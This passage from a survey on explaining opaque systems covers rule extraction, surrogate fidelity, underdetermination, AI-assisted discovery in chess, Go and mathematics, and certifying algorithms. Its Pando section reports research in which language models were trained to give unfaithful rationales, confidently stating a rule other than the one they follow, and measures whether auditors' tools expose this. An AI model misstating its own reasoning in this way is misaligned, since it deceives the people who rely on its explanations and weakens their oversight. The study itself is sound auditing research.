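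On the promoter task, the tree's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the network's. The same arithmetic as for the 1,000 cases implies that the tree was right on about 60 per cent of the promoter cases that the network got wrong, compared with about 17 per cent for voting. So the promoter tree was fairly good at finding promoters but would have been a poor guide to the network's errors.

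### Rules that outperform the network they imitate

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) go further than Craven and Shavlik, arguing that rules fitted to a network's answers can generalise better than rules fitted to the data, and sometimes better than the network itself.

NeuroRule finds its rules with an evolutionary search. A rule might read "if body mass index is above 32 and blood pressure is high, then diabetes". Every rule that applies to a case adds its weight to a class, and the rule set predicts the class with the largest total. A default rule handles any case that fits no other. The search keeps a population of 100 rule sets and scores each one by how often its predictions match the network's. It recombines and mutates the better ones for 200 generations. For comparison, Kodavanti and colleagues ran the same search with the true answers in place of the network's,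 which fits a readable model directly to the data.

They used three medical datasets, covering breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. For each, they trained a small network on patients whose measurements fell in the middle of the range and kept patients with extreme values for testing. They tried three cutoffs between middle and extreme, which gave nine comparisons. In eight of the nine, the rules fitted to the network's answers were more accurate on the patients with extreme values than the rules fitted to the data. They were also more accurate than the network itself in seven of the nine.

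The researchers then repeated the experiment with a search that also favoured short rule sets. The rules fitted to the network now had an average of between 1.5 and 14 conditions, down from between 39 and 197. Learning from the network no longer gave an advantage, and the rules fitted to it did better in only four of the nine comparisons. The table gives the average accuracy on extreme patients across all nine, calculated from the published results. The network's average was 77.5 per cent.

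| | No pressure to be short | Pressure to be short |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fitted to the data | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Rules fitted to the network's answers | 82.5% | 82.6% |

Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out noise in the data, so rules built to match its outputs don't include unnecessary conditions for odd cases. The second experiment fits that explanation. A short rule set already has little room for odd cases, so the smoothing would not improve it. The claim about generalisation therefore holds for the long rule sets in this study but not for the short ones, which are the only ones a doctor could reasonably be expected to use.

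Treating these rules as explanations of the network is also a problem. Kodavanti and colleagues report accuracy but not fidelity, although their figures set an upper limit on it. In one breast cancer comparison, the network was right on 75.9 per cent of extreme patients and the rules on 90.9 per cent. The two must have disagreed on at least 15 per cent of those patients, so fidelity was at most 85 per cent. The rules did better because they did not copy the network's mistakes. That helps if the aim is a good diagnosis, but anyone who used the rules to predict how the network would treat an unusual patient would often be wrong.

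In a third experiment, the researchers assumed that the original data were no longer available. They generated random inputs within each feature's range, had the network label them and evolved rules to match. The new rules were less accurate than those evolved with real patients in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. The researchers attribute this to the network's erratic behaviour in regions where it had little training data, which the rules now had to match as well. Any fidelity score depends on the inputs used in the test, so these rules may describe the network's behaviour across all inputs better than the earlier ones did, while being less useful for actual patients.

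### Many rules fit the same outputs

A rule that matches every recorded output of a system may still be wrong about other inputs. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several theories and isn't enough to show which is right. Suppose a system takes ten yes-or-no facts about an applicant and returns yes or no, so there are 1,024 possible inputs. Someone records the answers to 1,000 of them and finds a rule that matches every one. Each of the remaining 24 answers could be yes or no, so 2²⁴ rules, or about 16.8 million, fit the records perfectly. Any two of these rules differ on at least one untested input. Most real systems have far more possible inputs, and the records cover almost none of them.

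When several rules fit the records, people usually choose the simplest. That is sensible if the system's behaviour is simple, but no one can establish that from the records. For some of the sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues, the simplest rule, "it sorts every list", was false, and random tests were very unlikely to reveal the error.

Correlated features cause the same problem. Suppose all past loan applicants with incomes above £30,000 owned homes, and no others did. A rule about income and a rule about home ownership would have identical fidelity on those applications, but they would give different results for a tenant with an income above £30,000.

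Someone who can query the system has a way out of this particular difficulty. They can make up a well-paid tenant, submit the application and see which rule fails. An astronomer can't do that with a planet, so in this respect opaque systems are easier to study than much of nature. But the method only separates rules that somebody has already thought of comparing. (How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure is a separate question.)

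Queries have a second limit that would remain even if someone could try every input, because different procedures can produce the same outputs, as with the sorting networks. An explanation is faithful if it states what determined the system's output, so even a surrogate with 100 per cent fidelity can be unfaithful. Varying one input at a time can show that income affects the lender's answer, but not what the network computes between receiving the income and returning the answer.

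### Orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a well-known case where two theories fit the same observations. Kepler described orbits as ellipses. Newton later derived those ellipses from his law of gravity, which says that the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that predicts planets' positions might rely on either theory or on neither.

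In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then looked for signs of Newton's law of gravitation.

The network had only learned to output positions, so they first trained it further on examples of the true forces and had it predict the force at other points. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search looked for a formula that gave the network's force predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance. Vafa and colleagues ran it on five separate samples of 1,000 predictions. It returned five different formulas, and none was Newton's law. One was

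F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

in which distance plays no part. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. This time the search recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so neither the force data nor the search caused the earlier failures.

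Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that no short formula describes its force predictions well, and the search found a different poor fit each time. Either way, the formulas varied so much that a researcher who ran the search only once would have found one that did not hold for the next sample. The result also depends on extra training. It shows that the network did not readily adapt to predicting forces, which is only indirect evidence about how it had been predicting positions.

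The same study found a similar result with the board game Othello. Networks trained on game records almost always chose legal moves. When the researchers further trained one of them to reproduce the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had encoded enough about the board to choose legal moves, but those moves alone would not have revealed what it was missing.

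*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it had little chance of working out a force that depends on distance.

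Liu and colleagues therefore gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They varied how many past positions the networks could use and tested how well simple readouts of the internal activity recovered various quantities. When a network could use 100 past positions, the readouts recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, they recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

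Networks trained to predict the same orbits thus learned to represent different quantities. The networks closer to Kepler's description made better long-range predictions than those closer to Newton's, so choosing the best predictor would have meant passing over the networks closer to the deeper theory. Fitting a formula only to the predicted positions could hardly have distinguished the two kinds of network, since the true orbits satisfy both descriptions. The researchers needed access to the networks' internals and had to know in advance which quantities to look for.

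### Planted rules and misleading explanations

With most networks, nobody knows the true rule, so nobody can be sure whether an extracted rule is right. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training language models to follow rules that the researchers had chosen. They wanted to know how well these rules could be recovered from the models' outputs alone, and how much it helped to examine the models' internals as well.

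Each model made yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a policy, based on ten named facts. The planted rule was a decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. The researchers trained 720 models, all versions of the small language model Gemma 2 2B, and divided them equally into three kinds:

- Some learned to give a faithful rationale after each decision, which named the facts that the planted rule used.
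- Some learned to give an unfaithful rationale, which confidently described a different rule with no facts in common with the real one.
- Some learned to give decisions with no rationale.

The test was to predict a trained model's decisions. GPT-5.1 received ten randomly chosen inputs with the trained model's answers and wrote a rule, which GPT-4.1 then applied to 90 other inputs. In some versions, GPT-5.1 also received either the trained model's rationales or the output of one white-box tool, which reads the trained model's internals.

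Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let D be the recorded inputs and answers, V the model's rationale, W the output of the tool, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the best accuracy that any method could achieve with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the information that the tool's output carries about the model's answer beyond what the records, the rationale and the new input already provide. If this term is zero, the tool can't improve the best possible prediction. If it is 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. A complete and faithful rationale therefore leaves little for any tool to add. This limit applies to the best possible use of the information, so a tool could still help someone who uses the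 records poorly.

The table gives the share of decisions that the main methods predicted correctly. The margins of error are about two percentage points either way.

| Information used | No rationale | Faithful rationale | Unfaithful rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten answers and the model's rationales | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten answers and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
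| Ten answers and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Ten answers and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Ten answers and a vote among decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Reading the rationales worked better than any white-box tool when they were faithful, but seems to have done slight harm when they were unfaithful. The fall from 75.0 to 73.1 per cent is within the margins of error. The rules that GPT-5.1 wrote are clearer evidence, because they mentioned facts from the false rule more often than chance would predict (21.8 per cent against 15.2).

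Two white-box tools, gradients and relevance patching, raised accuracy by about three to six percentage points over the ten answers alone, regardless of what the model's rationales were like. Gradients measure how much the model's decision would shift if its representation of each fact changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this method. Relevance patching was especially good at identifying which facts mattered. On a score that penalises both missed facts and wrongly included ones, it reached 78.4 per cent for models without rationales, compared with 61.6 per cent for the ten answers alone.

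Circuit tracing and the other tools gave no reliable benefit, including one based on sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into labelled features. Zhong and colleagues found that their readings mostly reflected which fact the model was processing, or showed no link to the rule. They also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to build a better tool. After 78 experiments, its best method beat relevance patching by only one or two percentage points.

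The last row of the table shows the results of a program that sampled decision trees that fitted the ten answers and had them vote on each new case. It used no language model and had no inside access. Its one advantage was that the researchers had built in the assumption that the rule was a tree. For models with unfaithful rationales, it did about as well as the best white-box tool (78.5 per cent against 78.7), and for the others it came within about three percentage points. Knowing what form a rule takes eliminates most of the other rules that fit the same answers, but auditors of real systems rarely know the form.

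Underdetermination is clear in the results for larger trees. A tree that uses four facts has 16 end points, so ten answers must leave at least six unobserved. For models with these trees and no rationale, every method scored between 57 and 61 per cent, while always guessing the more common decision would have scored between 50 and 60. Relevance patching had its biggest lead, about ten percentage points, with only three answers, and the lead shrank as the number of answers grew.

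These were small models with simple rules, and the inputs were random. An auditor who could choose inputs to distinguish between possible rules should do better. But real systems are unlikely to follow rules as simple as a four-question tree, so it is worrying that most white-box tools did not help even here.

Auditors of real systems also lack a planted rule to compare an explanation with, so they must test faithfulness indirectly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests of explanations for single decisions can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these tests are sufficiency (whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the decision) and comprehensiveness (whether the decision changes without them).

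Suppose a lender's system approves anyone who has a job and savings, and also anyone who has a guarantor and a house. For an applicant with all four, the explanation "a job and savings" is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the guarantor and the house would have secured the loan anyway. The explanation "a job and a guarantor" is comprehensive but not sufficient, because the application would fail without those two facts, but they would not be enough on their own. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is right in general and that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants to know what they must keep to stay eligible needs a different answer from an inspector who wants to know what the system relied on.

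### Saving the phenomena

One reply to the argument from underdetermination is that its standard is too strict, because scientific theories are also underdetermined by evidence and people still use them. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) applies this reply to surrogates. It draws on constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. On this view, a good theory has to "save the phenomena", meaning it must be right about what people can observe but need not be true of anything hidden behind the observations.

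Müller and colleagues require the surrogate to match the system on every recorded case, so a fidelity of 99 per cent is not enough. If a new case contradicts the surrogate, the people who maintain it must revise it by a procedure set in advance. They must also document the records, the form of the rules and every revision, so that outsiders can check the work. When several surrogates match all the records, people may choose whichever is most useful to them.

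They tried this on a network that sorts abalone, a type of shellfish, into three age groups. For each animal, they recorded the network's answer and used a tool called LIME to estimate which measurements had affected it most. LIME does this by submitting thousands of slightly altered inputs to the network. An algorithm then built rules that each set a range for up to three measurements. After 4,177 animals and 187 revisions, it had 20 rules that matched the network's answer for every animal. The network was only 64 per cent accurate on validation data, so the rules reproduced its mistakes too.

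The approach has advantages over the usual practice of accepting a fidelity score and stopping there. Every known disagreement leads to a correction, and different people get answers to their questions from the same source. The small number of rules also matters, because a list of all 4,177 answers would match every record too but explain nothing.

But in this reply, Müller and colleagues make no claim about how the system reaches its answers, and they accept that several perfect surrogates may use different logic. Recording extra information, such as LIME's estimates, can rule out some of these surrogates, but there is still no special reason to think any remaining one is faithful. In the orbit case, a theory based on ellipses and one based on forces could both pass.

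Extracted rules also offer no guarantee about cases that nobody has recorded. They only have to match the existing records, whereas van Fraassen requires a theory that saves the phenomena to be right about everything observable, including what no one ever observes. The rules can therefore be wrong about the next case. The people who maintain them will then correct them, but this doesn't help anyone who has already relied on the old version.

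In the abalone example, a person can't use the rules to predict the network's answer without first querying the network. To find out which group of rules applies to a new animal, the person needs LIME's estimates for that animal, and LIME needs the network to produce them. The rules would therefore fail a test of comprehensibility that required people to apply them to new cases unaided, although they could still help someone review an answer already given.

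An inspector who wants to know how a lender treated last year's applicants may need only a surrogate that matches every decision. But a rejected applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the outcome is asking about a case that is not in the records. The surrogate can be used to predict the answer, but only submitting the altered application to the lender's system can confirm it.

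## What people have learned from the results of opaque searches

In rule extraction, a program finds the rule. People have also tried to find rules themselves, by studying what a search produced and stating the principle behind it. Chess endings are a good place to start because the answers are known to be perfect, so a puzzling move can't be a mistake.

### Two bishops against a knight

An endgame database lists every position of a few chess pieces with its result under best play. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmate. A position is won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that the opponent wins. The program applies these rules until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. The procedure is easy to follow, but the database gives only a result and a number of moves for each position, with no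 reasons.

In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories published database results for the chess ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. According to a study from 1851, this ending was a draw in all but trivial cases. The database showed that the bishops win from almost every position, though the win can take 66 moves.

Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, describe what happened when John Roycroft, a leading endgame scholar, tried to learn from it. Roycroft had already mastered rook against knight, and played won positions without a single wrong move when researchers tested him against a database. For the new ending, he divided a win of maximum length into five phases:

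1. White frees a trapped king or bishop, which may take a dozen moves.
2. Black retreats to a fortress, with the knight next to a corner square and the king beside it (about 14 moves).
3. White forces the black king out, using one of only four positions that stop Black from rebuilding the fortress in another corner (about 8 moves).
4. Black tries repeatedly to rebuild it anyway, until the king and knight end up at the edge of the board (more than 20 moves).
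5. Black loses the knight (about 12 moves).

The third phase contains a discovery that players can use, since they can learn four positions and aim for them. The fourth phase has a description but no method for playing it. Roycroft wrote that its moves were in no textbook and that parts of it were marked by "excruciating slowness and mystery". Roughly a third of the longest win therefore remained unexplained. Roycroft then played the ending against the database, which he had had little access to beforehand. Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that he had at least partly mastered the ending but could not master all of it.

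Stephen Muggleton, who later led the comprehension experiments at Osnabrück, turned part of the first phase into rules. Roycroft supplied sequences of moves with a commentary, and Muggleton took from them four yes-or-no questions (such as "can White take the knight?") and four kinds of move. A program then learned from 13 sequences which move to make in which situation. It produced a small set of decision trees, whose structure Roycroft found intuitively right. The trees covered at most 12 moves, and the questions had come from an expert's commentary, not from the database.

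Those questions may have mattered more than the learning program. Muggleton recounts that Ross Quinlan's early decision trees for chess endgames were provably correct but baffled chess experts. Being correct and in a readable format was not enough, because the trees also needed concepts that chess players could recognise. Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett got readable trees by first having an expert divide each problem into smaller ones.

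A player can win with only partial knowledge of an ending. In 1992 the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jon Speelman adjourned a tournament game that could lead to this ending. According to *A Database as a Second*, Timman prepared with published computer analysis and won. His win is good evidence that the analysis was useful, but it doesn't show that he had a general rule, because he could prepare for one particular position.

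### Go after AlphaGo

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, writes that Go players now study its games and try to learn from its unusual moves. Go has far too many positions for a perfect database, but players can study the games of programs that beat every human.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured how superhuman Go programs affected professional players. They used one such program to estimate the chance of winning after each of more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. They then compared these estimates with the program's estimates for alternative moves, which required 58 billion hypothetical game patterns. Scientific American reported that the quality of human moves stayed fairly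 level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017.

Players also began to depart from past games after fewer moves. Before AlphaGo, new moves contributed less to the quality of play, on average, than familiar ones. Shin and colleagues found that new moves became more frequent afterwards and were associated with better decisions. They suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore.

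This is strong evidence that professionals' moves improved, but weaker evidence that they understood more. A player could memorise a program's reply to a common opening without knowing why it works. The reply would still score well, partly because a similar program does the scoring, and it might count as new if no professional had played it before. To test whether players had grasped a principle, researchers would have to give them unfamiliar positions in which the memorised move is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

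Later work gives some reason to suspect copying. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, studied 749,190 professional moves from around the release of a strong Go program. Players improved most early in the game, and their moves matched the program's suggestions more often. Positions recur in openings, and memory helps most there. But players are also most uncertain in openings and so have the most to learn from a better principle. The pattern therefore fits both copying and learning a principle. Neither study includes a stated rule that anyone could test.

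### Searching for short programs

Go players have to work back from individual moves to whatever general idea lies behind them. In mathematics, researchers have made this easier by changing what the search produces. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, a DeepMind system that looks for a short program to generate a solution instead of looking for the solution directly.

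Their best-known result concerns cap sets. The points in this problem have n coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of these points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions the largest has four points. In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points to choose from, and the largest known cap set had 496.

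FunSearch used a fixed routine that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one to the set unless it would complete a line. The search only had to find a good way of setting the priorities. A language model wrote variations on earlier programs, an evaluator ran them, and the model then varied the programs that had produced the largest sets. One program produced a cap set with 512 points.

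Checking the set requires no understanding of that program. Any two points have exactly one third point that would complete their line, so a checker can confirm for each of the 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs that the third point is not in the set. A bare list of the 512 points would pass the same test, but its 4,096 digits would give a reader little idea where to look for a pattern.

The researchers could read the program, however, and noticed that it compared coordinates in mirrored positions. They used this to write an explicit construction from four groups of 128 points. One group, for example, is half of the 256 points with no zeros, selected by how many of three mirrored pairs match. Readers can tell from the construction exactly which points belong and why the total is 512, but not why this arrangement beats others or whether a larger one exists.

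The researchers learned more from a related search about cap sets in very high dimensions. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like cⁿ, and mathematicians had shown that c is at least 2.2180. FunSearch found a building block that raised this lower bound to 2.2184. The program that generated it treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and the researchers saw that rotating the coordinates within any group left the result unchanged. They then restricted the search to objects with this symmetry, which made larger cases manageable, and raised the bound to 2.2202. This was a demanding test of the pattern they had spotted, because the original program did not cover these larger cases.

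AlphaEvolve, a successor that DeepMind announced in 2025, can revise much longer programs. One of its results prompted the mathematician Terence Tao to find a more general construction, published as *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025). In the three-dimensional problem, each point has three whole-number coordinates from 0 to q − 1, and arithmetic wraps around at q, which is prime. A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point in the space has a line through it whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible.

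Leaving out points at random works fairly well. If the share left out is c ln q / q, a line keeps all its other points with probability

(1 − c ln q / q)^(q − 1) ≈ q^(−c).

About q² lines pass through each point, so about q^(2 − c) of them should survive. As long as c is below 2, at least one line through every point is very likely to survive, so about 2q² ln q points can be left out. Tao's construction leaves out about (1 + 1/ln 2)q² ln q, or 2.44q² ln q.

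The improvement comes from removing curved surfaces defined by quadratic equations. Such a surface has about q² points, and about half of all lines miss it, because many quadratic equations have no solution. If the same number of points were scattered at random, only about 37 per cent of lines would miss them. Removing a surface can therefore take points from fewer lines than removing the same number of points at random.

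Tao credits AlphaEvolve and Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, with inspiring the initial ideas, but humans produced the final proofs. These cover every dimension from three upwards as q grows, whereas running a program tests only the sizes someone tries. Here a person can state the rule, prove it and explain where the gain comes from.

A search over programs doesn't guarantee a readable result. AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The published answer is a list of points whose coordinates are very long numbers. Anyone with a computer can verify the distances, but it's not obvious from the list how to arrange spheres in 12 dimensions.

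### A circuit with disconnected parts that mattered

Physical designs can be even harder to understand, because they may depend on things that their descriptions leave out. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The search adjusted 1,800 bits that configured 100 cells on a reprogrammable chip, and Thompson scored each candidate by running it on the chip itself. The circuit had no clock, and its components reacted in billionths of a second, so it wasn't clear how they could measure waves that lasted thousands of times longer. After a few thousand generations, the circuit separated the two tones perfectly.

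Thompson fixed cells at constant values, one after another, to find out which were needed. Some had no connections through which they could affect the output, but the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. They presumably affected their neighbours through the power supply or some other electrical interaction that the circuit diagram didn't show. The same configuration also performed worse on another part of the chip.

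Later measurements by Thompson and Paul Layzell showed that the circuit was inactive during each input pulse, yet reacted to the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of its end. They could supply any input, alter any cell and measure the chip directly. They worked out parts of the mechanism, but had no short design rule that an engineer could use to build a second circuit.

Unlimited new examples helped only a little here because the configuration bits were a poor way to describe what the chip did. Human designers usually avoid this problem by using a clock and treating every signal as 0 or 1, which lets them ignore most of the physics. The evolutionary search didn't have these restrictions, so it could use any property of that particular chip that raised the score, including ones that engineers had no convenient way to describe.

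### Concepts from inside AlphaZero

In the cases so far, people learned mainly from what a search produced. With AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, researchers could also examine the network that chose its moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many familiar human concepts in the network's internal activity, even though the program had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later looked for concepts that human players did not already have, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

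Researchers searched the internal activity of AlphaZero's network for directions that distinguished its preferred lines of play from inferior ones, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if another network could learn it from examples and it was not already typical of human games. They then found positions in which each remaining concept was strongly present.

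The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. They first chose moves in some of these positions without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions that involved the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first ones.

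The grandmaster study tests understanding more directly than the Go studies do, because its final positions were new. The grandmasters seem to have learned something they could apply, even though nobody gave them the kind of written rule that Michie's criteria require. But only four people took part, and without a comparison group, some of the improvement could have come from practice or from a general feel for AlphaZero's style.

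The teaching material consisted of outputs (positions and moves), but AlphaZero's internals determined which positions were grouped together. Someone with only AlphaZero's games could have collected its most surprising moves and might have noticed some of the same ideas. It would have been much harder to tell that two surprising moves, in positions that looked nothing alike, were examples of one concept. Sorting the positions by familiar features such as king safety would have favoured concepts that people already knew.

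It is therefore unclear how much access to the network's internals added to the teaching. A good test would be to give a second group of grandmasters the same amount of practice on examples chosen from AlphaZero's games alone. If both groups improved equally, black-box access would have been enough for teaching, even if it revealed nothing about how the network represented the concepts.

Examining a network's internals may also become less useful in the layers closer to its final decision. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. The deeper layers might use concepts that people lack, or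 they might store familiar ones in a form that the test missed. Either way, listing the known concepts found in a network does not explain how it picks a move.

### Does every good solution have a graspable reason?

Endgame databases allow a fairly clean test of whether every solution that works does so for a reason people could understand if they looked hard enough, since no errors or noise complicate the search for a rule.

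Some endings do support the idea. A player can win with a rook against a bare king by following a short strategy built from a few concepts, several of them introduced by the computer scientist Ivan Bratko. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) defines them exactly. For example, the rook "divides" the kings if its row or column lies strictly between theirs. It is "exposed" if the white king can't reach it in time to protect it. With White to move, this means the white king is at least two king moves further from the rook than the black king is. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that White can win this ending on any square board larger than three by three, whereas a database covers only the board size it was computed for.

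People have also found short rules for Dou Shou Qi, a Chinese board game in which animals of different ranks capture one another. *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (2016) converted databases for two-piece endings into decision trees. The trees showed that parity (whether a number is odd or even) is important, and that these endings are never drawn when material is equal. The paper computed databases for up to four pieces but left trees for the larger endings to future work.

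The hardest test for people was king and queen against king and two bishops. With symmetry taken into account, a database of this ending has

462 × 32 × 32 × 64 = 30,277,632

entries for each side to move. The factors count the arrangements of the kings, the squares available to each bishop and the squares available to the queen. In the late 1980s Roycroft sent 13 chess masters and analysts a single winning line of maximum length, 71 moves, and asked them to describe its main features. Michie and Hayes-Michie received three replies.

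The masters who replied disagreed about the basic structure. One saw no special phases. Another saw three, ending after moves 10, 43 and 71, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The third drew the boundaries at moves 5, 24 and 60 and explained many short manoeuvres, none of them new, but could find no pattern in how to order them correctly. This master suspected that there might not be one and asked whether the phases people describe are "really there".

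Three replies to a letter can't show that no rule exists. Ten people never answered, and those who did had only one line of play to study. The third master wanted more examples and had identified a possible drawing position that further database queries could check. Roycroft made progress with two bishops against a knight, where he had more to study, which suggests that extra examples would have helped. But the replies do show how easily experts can describe the same perfect play in different but equally sensible ways. The sheepdog comparison is a vivid description, but it wouldn't help a player choose a specific queen move.

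The answer also depends on what counts as a reason. Every winning move has a reason in the sense that someone could list all the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on until the end of the game. The entire database even has a short description, which consists of the rules of chess and the backward procedure that generates it. A player could not use either of these during a game. A useful short rule must also be easy to apply, and a perfect solution does not guarantee that such a rule exists. For chess as a whole, readable rules are still far from producing strong play. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026), the rules that a program learned from game data approximated a human beginner better than a random baseline did.

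People may do better if they stop trying to explain the shortest win. The third master pointed out that a player needs only an organised procedure that works, even if it takes longer. The grandmaster John Nunn took a broadly practical approach in three books, published between 1992 and 1995, that analysed more than twenty of Ken Thompson's databases. With such a procedure, someone can learn to win a position that used to baffle experts. The procedure may still not explain the database's move, because that move can belong to a faster plan that nobody has managed to describe.

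## Checking an output without understanding it

People can often check a result they can't explain if it comes with the right supporting material. To show that a 200-digit number isn't prime, for example, someone only has to produce two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. Finding them might take a large computer months, but anyone can do the multiplication without knowing how the computer found them. The two numbers are a certificate, the extra material that makes an output easy to check. In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on much the same basis, although nobody could then explain it from beginning to end.

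### Answers that come with a witness

An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an answer y, and the user has no way of knowing whether y is right. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness w, which *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) describes as an easily verified proof that no bug has compromised the output. A checker takes x, y and w and accepts y only if w shows that y is right for x.

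A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and a valid two-colouring gives the two ends of every line different colours. An ordinary program for deciding whether a graph has such a colouring answers yes or no, and a wrong "no" looks just like a right one. Mehlhorn's slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, use the example of a program that supplies a colouring with every "yes" and a cycle of odd length with every "no".

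To check a "yes", the checker confirms that each line joins points of different colours. For a "no", suppose the witness is the cycle A–B–C–D–E–A. If A is red, then B must be blue, C red, D blue and E red, but E is joined to A, which is also red. Every cycle with an odd number of points fails like this, because alternating the colours gives the last point the same colour as the first. So the checker only needs to confirm that all the lines in the cycle belong to the graph, that the cycle ends where it began and that its length is odd.

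A program can find either witness in a single pass. In each separate piece of the graph, it colours one point red, that point's neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on, recording how it reached each point. If no line joins two points of the same colour, the program has found a colouring. If a line does, the program traces both ends back until the two trails meet. Since the ends have the same colour, the lengths of the trails are either both even or both odd, so they add up to an even number. Adding the line between the ends completes a loop of odd length.

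The user doesn't need to know any of this. The colouring could come from a trained network or a lucky guess, and an answer the checker accepts would still be right. Mehlhorn points out that the owner can even keep the program secret and publish only the checker.

Mehlhorn also sets three conditions for a good witness. A valid one must exist exactly when the answer is right, there must be an elementary argument that a valid witness makes the answer right, and testing the witness must be trivial. The condition about an elementary argument is a demand for comprehensibility, although it applies to the witness and not to the program. Greatest common divisors meet it easily. If a program gives 21 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105, its witness can be the equation

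21 = 5 × 105 − 2 × 252.

The number 21 divides both 252 and 105. Any number that divides both also divides the right-hand side of the equation, which equals 21, so it can't be larger than 21.

*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* recounts how certificates came into wide use in one software library because a program had been giving wrong answers. The program tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing, and it declared some planar graphs non-planar. Around 1995 the library's developers adopted certifying algorithms and rewrote all their programs. The new test returns either a description of a drawing without crossings or a part of the graph that makes such a drawing impossible. That part always has one of two basic shapes: five points all joined to one another, or three houses each joined to the same three wells. Showing that every non-planar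 graph contains one of these shapes takes a substantial theorem, but the user only has to know that neither shape can be drawn without crossings.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem. About a century ago the mathematician David Hilbert gave a definition of proof that makes this precise, which Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, quotes. A proof is a sequence of formal statements. Each statement must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones, of the form "A" and "A implies B", where B is the new statement. For example:

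1. 12 is a multiple of 4 implies 12 is even.
2. 12 is a multiple of 4.
3. 12 is even.

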